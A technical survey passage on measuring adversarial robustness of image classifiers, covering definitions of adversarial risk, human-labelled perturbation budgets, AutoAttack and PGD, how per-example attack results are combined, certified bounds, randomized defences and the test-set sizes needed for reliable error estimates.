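Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, set out three definitions of adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker can succeed on a randomly drawn input. Let $h$ be the classifier and $c$ the function that gives the true label. The attacker replaces $x$ with some $x'$ at a distance of at most $r$, and succeeds if

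- $h(x') \neq h(x)$, under the prediction-change definition;
- $h(x') \neq c(x)$, under the corrupted-instance definition;
- $h(x') \neq c(x')$, under the error-region definition.

Robust test error follows the corrupted-instance definition because it compares every answer with the label of the original input. It agrees with the error-region definition if no allowed change alters the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Agreement with the prediction-change definition also requires the classifier to be right about every original input.

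They recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which a successful attack always means that the classifier is wrong about the input it is given. A perfect classifier therefore has an error-region risk of zero. Its risk can be large under the other two definitions, as with the perfectly accurate classifier of alternating strips, whose robust error was 100%.

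Their main example shows that a fixed label can mislead in both directions. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the attacker may flip a limited number of them. The true label is "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1, and the classifier applies the same rule to a list it has learned. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the learned list has the same 5 plus 15 irrelevant ones. The classifier almost always answers "no", and its clean error is about 3.1%.

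If the attacker can flip up to five bits, setting the 5 relevant bits to 1 makes the true label "yes", but the classifier almost always still answers "no", so its error-region risk is practically 100%. Its fixed-label risk, calculated from the formula that Diochnos and colleagues derive, is only 4.7%, because it still gives the label that was correct before the flips. At this budget, the fixed-label count ranks it far ahead of a classifier that had learned the true list exactly, which would have a fixed-label risk of 100% and an error-region risk of zero.

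The error-region definition is difficult to use because it requires the true label of every altered input. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when those labels cannot be obtained. The approximations are good only when ε is small enough that altering an input does not change its true label.

A few researchers have built tasks in which a program can recompute the true label. In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues defined the correct class as the one with the largest sum of certain inputs, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct class. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used drawings of curves that either cross themselves or don't. When they altered the parameters that generate a curve and recomputed its label, the most effective attack reduced their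 network's accuracy only to 94.8%, from a clean accuracy of 98.75%. Larger alterations changed the true label more often, and sometimes made the drawing easier to classify.

The same network did far worse against direct attacks on the pixels. Changes that were very hard to see, with an L2 size of 0.15, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. A curve that visibly crosses itself still does so after such a change, so the resulting misclassifications are real errors.

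### Asking people what they see

For photographs and handwriting, the closest thing to a true label is what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter what people see but not the model's answer, and called the changed images invariance adversarial examples. They defined $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that would give an image $x$ a different true class. If a model keeps its answer under every change up to some ε larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it gives the same answer for $x$ and for an image of a different class, so it must misclassify at least one of them.

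In a test on MNIST, a program took 100 random test digits. For each one, it searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget permitted. One author also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on a new label.

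| L-infinity budget | Made by the program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% changed | 26% changed |
| 0.4 | 37% changed | 88% changed |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, but a better editor could only raise it, so a budget of 0.4 is clearly too large for MNIST. Even 0.3 is doubtful. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a slightly smaller budget, 0.25, because people could still read the altered digits, but those alterations were designed to fool a network. Changes designed to alter the digit itself are far more effective within the same budget.

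Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label, which is wrong for many of these digits.

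Networks trained for robustness also did worse than an undefended one on this test. Among the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at the same budget never did. The ordinary test set had not exposed this weakness, probably because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened and include few in-between shapes.

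The budget ε should therefore be below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for every test image, not just below the average over the images. Such a budget may be very small. For example, a photograph of a small object has a small $\varepsilon^*$ in the L2 norm, because an attacker can paint over the object without changing much else. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

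### The usual budget on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably fooled human labellers, and they criticise defences that aim for robustness at 32/255. The usual limit of 8/255 is much smaller, but even that seems to change the correct label of some images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the failures of the network that leads the RobustBench table with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39% of the 727 invalid images, and the rest showed no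 clear object.

When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273), so its robust test error fell from 26.29% to 20.51%. They also estimated that people would label 90.46% of the attacked images correctly, assuming that people correctly label every image that the network labels correctly.

Three labellers from one research team are too few for much confidence in the exact figures. The 2,629 images also include 632 that the network misclassified without an attack, and some of these may have been hard to recognise from the start. But the attack accounts for much of the difficulty, since average accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. The figure of 727 may also be too low, because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, and nobody searched within the budget for changes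 that would fool people.

*RobustBench* assumes that changes of 8/255 do not alter an image's true label, and for most images this appears correct. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an exception, an attack that turned a picture of a house into something like a road. It argues that evaluators should consider whether a change has altered what the image shows before calling the model's new answer a failure.

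Telling whether a picture's correct label has changed requires asking people, because even a robust model's new answer is poor evidence that it has. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. The four classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority view of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time. This result exaggerates the classifiers' weakness because the images were built to make them disagree. On images built to split other pairs, the classifiers and 17 further models from RobustBench did better than chance but still worse than people.

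### Overlapping classes

A large budget can also make some errors unavoidable for every classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with one class below zero and the other above. A classifier that switches its answer at zero has no clean error. But with ε = 0.1, an attacker can move any point between −0.1 and 0.1 across zero, so the robust error is 10%.

No other classifier can do better. The attacker can move a point at −0.15, from the left class, and a point at 0.05, from the right class, to the same position, −0.05. The classifier can give only one answer there, so it must get one of them wrong. Every point between −0.2 and 0 can be paired in this way with the point 0.2 to its right. These pairs make up 20% of the inputs, so any classifier fails on at least 10% of the inputs.

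Two examples with different labels conflict if the attacker can move both to the same point, which for the usual norms means that they are within 2ε of each other. For two classes, Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, uses these conflicts to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can reach. The calculation matches examples of one class with examples of the other, and the error depends on the largest share that can be matched in pairs the attacker can merge. With more classes, the attacker may be able to move three or more examples with different labels to a single point, where a classifier can get at most one of them right. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the calculation to such groups, but found that doing it in full took too much computation and developed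 approximations that take less.

Standard image datasets contain few such conflicts at the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance between the closest training images with different labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, or about 54/255, while a budget of 8/255 creates conflicts only between images less than 16/255 apart. They prove that if all examples of different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has no robust error. An example moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and at least ε from every other. They add that a finite dataset cannot rule out closer pairs among uncollected images.

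*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tests resistance to random corruption with ε set at half the smallest distance between examples of different classes. This guarantees that no two examples conflict, but the budget would be too large for adversarial attacks. With the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, it is about 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on MNIST, and people's labels have been seen to change at smaller budgets on both. The closest image of another class in the dataset may be much farther away than the closest image that people would label differently, so it is better to treat half the separation as an upper limit on ε.

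A more pessimistic estimate starts from the Bayes error, the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach when some inputs could belong to more than one class. If 5% of identical-looking inputs belong to a second class, even the best classifier is wrong about that 5%. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises this minimum, because it spreads each example's label to nearby inputs and so increases the overlap between classes. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents whose distribution is known exactly, the Bayes error is 8.54%. At ε = 0.15, they calculate that robust accuracy cannot exceed 85.72%, and a network trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%. The limit fell as they increased ε.

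Zhang and Sun calculate a limit on robust accuracy of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255. However, the leader on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and its accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high. Unless AutoAttack has missed many errors, the limit is wrong. A likely cause is that Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of images in 3,072 dimensions from a limited sample, which is much harder than describing two crescents. In response to evidence that the classes are well separated, they note that over a third of CIFAR-10 images received differing labels when several people annotated them. This disagreement shows that the Bayes error is above zero, but it doesn't support a limit as low as 67%.

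The separation results don't rule out a classifier with a robust test error near zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But if Bartoldson and colleagues are right about the invalid images, such a classifier would have to keep the original label on some images that people no longer recognise, as the provably robust network did on MNIST.

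## Running the attacks and combining their results

Robust test error depends on whether any allowed change to an example makes the model wrong, and there are far too many changes to try them all. Evaluators therefore run several attacks, each of which searches the allowed changes differently, and keep a single list of the examples the model gets wrong.

### The procedure

The evaluator first runs the model on the clean examples and marks the ones it misclassifies. The evaluator then runs the first attack on every unmarked example and marks those the model now misclassifies. Each later attack runs only on the examples that are still unmarked. Robust test error is the number of marked examples divided by the total number of test examples.

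```
broken = empty set
for each test example i:
    if f(x[i]) ≠ y[i]: add i to broken
for each attack, and each restart of it:
    for each i not in broken:
        x' = attack(f, x[i], y[i], ε)
        if x' is a valid input within the budget and f(x') ≠ y[i]:
            add i to broken
robust test error = size of broken / N
```

In the earlier example, a model misclassifies 150 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack breaks 300 of the other 850. If a second attack breaks 40 of the 550 survivors and a third breaks 5 of the remaining 510, then 495 images are either misclassified or successfully attacked, and the robust test error is 49.5%.

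Skipping examples that an earlier attack has already broken only saves time, since one failure is enough to count an example as an error. The order of the attacks also hardly affects the total, but it does change how many failures are attributed to each attack. The third attack above added only five images, but it may still be the strongest of the three, because the other two ran first.

The last check in the code measures the size of the change and runs the model on the altered image again, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the attack program's report of success.

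### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's confidence in the true label. The loss rises as that confidence falls. Against an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
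3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the budget or outside the valid range. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat from step 2, typically between 20 and 1,000 times.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

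PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step increases the loss, even though the model misclassifies another point within the budget. Evaluators therefore run it again from other random starting points. These repeats are called restarts, and an example counts as broken if any run succeeds.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found several faults in ordinary PGD. Its result depends heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose. Its progress usually stalls after a few steps, so running 1,000 steps does not necessarily make the attack strong. PGD can also fail completely when it uses the cross-entropy loss. If a network is almost certain of the true label, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

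They show this with a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper, *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the network's raw scores by a positive constant doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted labels stay the same. But it restored the gradient, and the same attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

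Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune anything. It runs four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
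- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them; on datasets with more classes it takes the nine that score highest on the clean image.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also with nine targets. The example is broken if that change fits within the budget.
- **Square** makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries. It uses only the model's output scores, so a useless gradient doesn't affect it.

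The loss in the second attack is built to withstand the scaling problem. For true label $y$ and target $t$ it is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z$ are the raw scores and $z_{(k)}$ is the kth highest. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and changes nothing. The loss becomes positive when the target label overtakes the true one.

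Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used PGD with 180 restarts.

They also ran each attack on its own over the whole test set. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four networks, converted to robust test error, for budgets of 8/255 or very slightly less. The networks are the one from Mądry and colleagues, the level-set network, one trained by bilateral adversarial training, and one that uses k-winners-take-all, an unusual design described below. The averages are calculated from the four single-attack results.

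| Network | Clean error | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | Average of the four | Joined per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 55.25% | 55.72% | 55.25% | 46.90% | 53.28% | 55.96% |
| Bilateral training | 7.20% | 40.91% | 66.39% | 68.81% | 35.78% | 52.97% | 70.65% |
| Level sets | 18.70% | 20.33% | 58.84% | 59.27% | 52.01% | 47.61% | 59.78% |
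| k-winners-take-all | 20.72% | 60.01% | 67.66% | 20.72% | 79.56% | 56.99% | 81.50% |

No single attack is best on all four networks, and three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one. APGD with cross-entropy raises the level-set network's error less than two points above its clean error. FAB does not succeed on any example for the k-winners-take-all network. Targeted APGD was the most dependable across the full set of 49 models, where it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

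### Joining results per example

Averaging over attacks gives the wrong ranking here. The level-set network has the best average robustness of the four, and the bilateral network is slightly ahead of Mądry's. But an attacker who can run all four attacks gets a wrong label from the bilateral network on 70.65% of images and from Mądry's on 55.96%. The average measures robustness against an attacker who picks one of the four methods at random and gives up if it fails, which is an unrealistic basis for judging a defense.

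Adding weak attacks also lowers the average, which makes a model look more robust. A fifth attack that did nothing would pull every average towards the clean error but leave the joined figure unchanged. Croce and colleagues list averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that tested many combinations of attacks and defences.

Taking the highest single result is better than averaging, but it still misses errors because different attacks succeed on different images. On the bilateral network, FAB alone gives a robust test error of 68.81%, and the other three attacks succeed on another 184 of the 10,000 images.

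The difference can be much larger when the results depend more on chance. Stutz and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. One model was trained with ordinary adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The other was trained with their own method, CCAT, which trains a model to have low confidence on altered images. Both models could withhold a prediction when their confidence was low, so the figures are not directly comparable with the others in this section.

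| Model | Best single run | Next four runs | All attacks and restarts, joined per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.1% | between 51.4% and 52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | between 12.5% and 13.7% | 39.1% |

On the first model, the best single run accounts for nearly all the errors in the combined result. On CCAT, the best run falls 15.5 points short of the combined 39.1%, and the second-best reaches barely a third of that total, so the runs must be succeeding on largely different images. Reporting only the best run would put CCAT 28.5 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training, whereas the combined results put it 16.9 points ahead.

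The CCAT result also gives some reason to doubt the 39.1%. If each new run finds images that the others missed, an 85th run would probably find a few more. The total is more likely to be close to the true value on the first model, where the top five runs agree to within a point.

### Lower and upper bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that an example is safe, so the measured error is only a lower bound on the true robust test error.

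An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer for a particular example. The condition for linear classifiers, $y(w^\top x+b) > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, is a certificate, and an exact one. For deep networks, certification methods typically calculate a limit on how far the scores could move and check whether the true label would still come first. The limit is usually too pessimistic, so a method can fail to certify an example that is in fact safe. Certified error is the share of examples without such a proof, clean mistakes included, and

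$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{true robust test error} \;\le\; \text{certified error}$$

The verifiably robust network in 92nd place on the RobustBench table has 32.64% robust accuracy under attack and 32.24% proved robust accuracy, so its true robust test error is between 67.36% and 67.76%. Of the 10,000 test images, 6,736 are misclassified or successfully attacked, 3,224 are proved safe against any attack within the perturbation budget, and 40 are undecided.

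These bounds also show that the seven entries ranked below this network are certainly less robust, since each has a measured error of at least 70.65%. The entry directly above it has a measured error of 65.78% and no listed certificate. An attack that broke another 2% of images would move that entry below this network.

Croce and Hein give a similar case on MNIST. The most robust network they tested had been trained for certification. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack found a robust error of 6.04%, and a proof showed it was at most 6.68%. The attack in the paper that introduced the network had found only 3.62%, so it had missed at least two fifths of the breakable images, even though the network was designed to be easy to analyse.

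Few networks have bounds this close together. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. They rank the models on the leaderboard by attacks alone because a certificate would leave a wide gap between the bounds for most of them.

### Three entries that fell on re-evaluation

Without an upper bound, only a better attack can reveal an underestimate. RobustBench therefore accepts outside evaluations, and three of its entries show how large the corrections can be.

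| Entry | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, re-evaluated | Robust test error, before and after | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2nd place) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 24.72% → 26.90% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| Stable neural ODE (16th) | 71.28% | 64.20% | 28.72% → 35.80% | APGD run on a related network |
| k-winners-take-all (94th) | 18.50% | 7.40% | 81.50% → 92.60% | Square with 30 restarts |

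MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks, and its developers applied it to the network that now leads the table with 73.71%. Under plain AutoAttack, the add-on seemed to make that network 1.57 points more robust, which would have put the modified version first. The re-evaluation used BPDA, which computes labels with the real network but replaces one component with a smoother one when computing the gradient. With this correction, the network is 0.61 points less robust with the add-on than without it.

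The second entry also builds on an existing network, adding a block based on differential equations. The evaluators attacked the original network, which they could do with ordinary gradients, and many of the resulting images also fooled the modified one. The original has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the modified network's apparent gain of almost five points turned into a loss of more than two.

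The paper that introduced the third entry, a k-winners-take-all network, reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient gives no useful guidance. Square, which doesn't use gradients, could still fool the network when given more attempts. According to the leaderboard, a specially designed attack reduced the robust accuracy of another network of this kind to 0.16%.

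In all three cases the new component interfered with the attack more than it protected the network. Corrections this large are unusual. In the April 2026 table, outside evaluations had lowered 16 of the 99 entries below their AutoAttack figures, 11 of them by 0.13 points or less. But nobody has designed a special attack for most of the other 83, so their figures may be too high.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

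If Square breaks many images that the gradient attacks missed, something is wrong with the gradient attacks, because an attacker who knows the whole network should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. Since the k-winners-take-all case, AutoAttack has printed a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The leaderboard flags the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE entries as potentially unreliable, but not MeanSparse, so the absence of a warning is not much reassurance.

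Another simple check is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change an image. Robust accuracy must then fall to about zero, unless the model gives the same answer for every image. If it doesn't fall, the attack is faulty.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more demanding check, the binarization test. The idea is to plant an adversarial example where the attack ought to find it. For each test image, the evaluator:

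1. draws random altered images well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit;
2. feeds them all through the network up to its last layer, which stays unchanged;
3. replaces the last layer with a new one, trained to tell the inner images from those at the limit;
4. runs the original attack on this new two-way classifier, starting from the clean image.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every image at the limit is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the clean image. If the layer can't separate them, the evaluator skips that test image. The attack's score is the share of test images for which it finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

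The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences. One of the other two had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its evaluation scored 0.04, meaning the attack missed 96% of the planted weaknesses. It missed them because a programming mistake let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the mistake and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

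The test's difficulty depends on its setup, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test means little. One of the two flawed evaluations probably passed for this reason, since random tries succeeded more than 75% of the time.

In the other flawed evaluation that passed the binarization test, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. On images that the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The binarization test cannot detect this because its two-way classifier is always right about the clean image. Marking clean mistakes first prevents the problem, since the predicted and true labels are the same for every remaining image.

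Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Failing it casts doubt on the evidence for a defence but doesn't settle whether the defence is robust. Four of the improved attacks in the study broke the defences they targeted but still scored below 0.95.

The attack software can also be flawed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on computation for each attack. For every network, they combined the results of all the attacks into a best-known curve of robust accuracy against ε, and scored each attack by how closely its curve matched the combined one. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any ε.

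The benchmark paper *AttackBench* (2024) reports that, for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in ART, a widely used software library. The main difference in the code was that ART started the attack from five random points and the original from one. More restarts normally make an attack stronger, but the amount of computation was fixed, so each of the five runs presumably got too few steps to succeed.

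Cinà and colleagues also found attacks that crashed on certain inputs or mixed up the label numbers, and libraries that returned the last image the attack produced instead of the best one. All these faults lower the measured robust error. The scores are also limited because the best-known curve comes from the same 102 attacks. If all of them fail against a network that isn't robust, some attack will still get a high score.

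A fixed set of checks can't replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 published defences. The developers of almost all of them had already tested their defences with adapted attacks, but all 13 still lost much of their reported accuracy. No single method worked on every defence, and the team concluded that this kind of evaluation can't be automated. AutoAttack's designers similarly call it a minimal test, so a new defence that does well against it has passed only the first stage.

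### Randomized classifiers

All of this assumes that the model always gives the same image the same label. Some defences are random by design. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's changes. The classifier then labels the cleaned image, so two runs on the same input can give different labels.

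The usual definition doesn't work for a model with random predictions. It counts an example as broken if any one of many attempts produces a wrong label, and a random model will eventually produce one by chance. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that this happens even with an unaltered image if the evaluator keeps running it. Suppose a model labels an image correctly 99% of the time, whatever the attacker does. The chance that it is right on all of 84 restarts like those in the SVHN experiment is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%. The evaluator would probably count the image as broken even though the attacks had no effect.

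This also removes the guarantee that a measured error is never too high. Evaluators have to decide what they want to count, and there are at least three reasonable choices. Take an image whose most harmful altered version gets the right label in 60% of runs:

| What the evaluator counts | Contribution of this image |
|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one run | 0.4 |
| Whether the answer is wrong after averaging many runs | 0, most likely |
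| Chance of at least one error in ten runs | 0.994 |

The first choice suits an attacker who gets a single try. It replaces the right-or-wrong indicator in the definition with a probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_r\big[f_r(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\big]$$

where $r$ stands for the model's random choices. Croce and Hein estimated something close to this. They averaged over five runs and took, for each image, the attack that did best on average.

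Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, prefer the second. They treat the model as if it averaged its scores over infinitely many runs, which makes it deterministic again, and approximate that average with 50 runs. This made the results more consistent: in three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% with single runs, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs. Averaging is the right choice if the deployed system also averages many runs. If the system runs once per image, the average describes a different and probably better system.

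The third choice suits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that is right with probability $p$ on each run is right $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. Its robust accuracy therefore falls with every extra try, even if the attacker never changes the image. A fixed model gives the same answer on every try, so its accuracy stays the same. The paper concludes that defences should avoid randomness where possible, and the argument is strong for a system that anyone can query cheaply.

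Randomness also makes the attacks harder to run, because the gradient changes from run to run. Attackers usually average the gradient over several runs, often 20, before each step. With defences like DiffPure, computing the gradient through the long cleaning process also takes so much memory that earlier evaluators approximated it. The original evaluation of DiffPure reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Du and colleagues found a way to compute the full gradient and measured 42.75% on a sample of 510 images.

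Du and colleagues also found an error in the other direction. An earlier attack on the same defence gave a robust accuracy of 46.88%, but the evaluation counted an image as broken after one wrong answer, so some of the failures were due to chance. When they reran the attack and averaged 50 runs per image, robust accuracy was 61.57%.

To see whether the randomness itself protects a model, Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seed of three such defences, so that each added the same noise every time. Two were about as robust as before. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67%, but returned to 88% when the model rotated among just three fixed noise patterns. They took this as evidence that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step. The much lower figure from the full-gradient attack suggests that a good part of the 88% came from the weakness of their attack.

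AutoAttack does not handle randomized models well by default. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), it detects them but only prints a warning that is easy to miss, and the version recommended for them has only gradient attacks, which can fail when the gradient is misleading. RobustBench excludes randomized models, partly because robust accuracy is defined differently for them than for the models it ranks.

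## How many test examples are enough

Strong attacks need so much computation that evaluators often run them on only part of the test set. Measuring clean error takes one pass through the network per image, while an attack repeats a similar calculation many times. In the SVHN experiment with 84 restarts, Stutz and colleagues ran one version of PGD for 200 steps from each of 50 starting points, and another for 1,000 steps from each of 11. Together, these two attacks required up to 21,000 gradient calculations per image, and the experiment included five other attacks.

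AutoAttack needs less computation but is still slow. *GREAT Score* (2023) timed it on 15 CIFAR-10 models and found averages of 3.6 to 61 seconds per image. At those speeds, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 10 hours for the fastest model and 7 days for the slowest. Less robust models take less time because AutoAttack skips images it has already attacked successfully.

### Common sample sizes

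In their 2020 paper, Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images and measured clean error on 9,000. RobustBench attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and colleagues considered it infeasible to attack all 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set, so they picked 5,000 at random. They use the same 5,000 for every model and publish the list.

Papers on certification often use fewer images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and certifying one image took 100,000 copies. The paper certified 500 ImageNet images and reports using the full CIFAR-10 test set, but according to *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), the 2019 paper's released code uses only 500 CIFAR-10 images. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10.

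Small subsets are also common in recent work on attacks and defences. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) tested its defence on 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed ones, which took several hours on a powerful graphics processor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked 500 correctly classified images in most of its experiments and 100 in one part. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a defence that cleans images before classifying them, used 512 random images from each of four datasets. It justifies this by the computation needed to run several attacks and by the practice of earlier papers, including *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure. Earlier practice is a weak reason, because the number of images needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

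### The standard error

Suppose a model would correctly classify a share $p$ of all images of a certain kind under attack. Score each test image 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. A single score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. For $n$ independently drawn images the variances add up to $np(1-p)$, and dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard deviation of the measured robust accuracy, called its standard error, is therefore

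$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Robust test error has the same standard error as robust accuracy, since swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the formula. About 95% of the time, the measured value is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the measured value in the formula instead.

The table gives the 95% margin of error for a robust accuracy of 74%, which is near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The last column is for an evaluator who only wants the result on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

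| Images attacked | Standard error | Margin for images in general | Margin for the fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | ±8.6 points | ±8.6 points |
| 500 | 2.0 | ±3.8 | ±3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.7 | ±2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1.2 | ±0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ±0.9 | 0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The margin is widest at a robust accuracy of 50%, where 1,000 images give ±3.1 percentage points.

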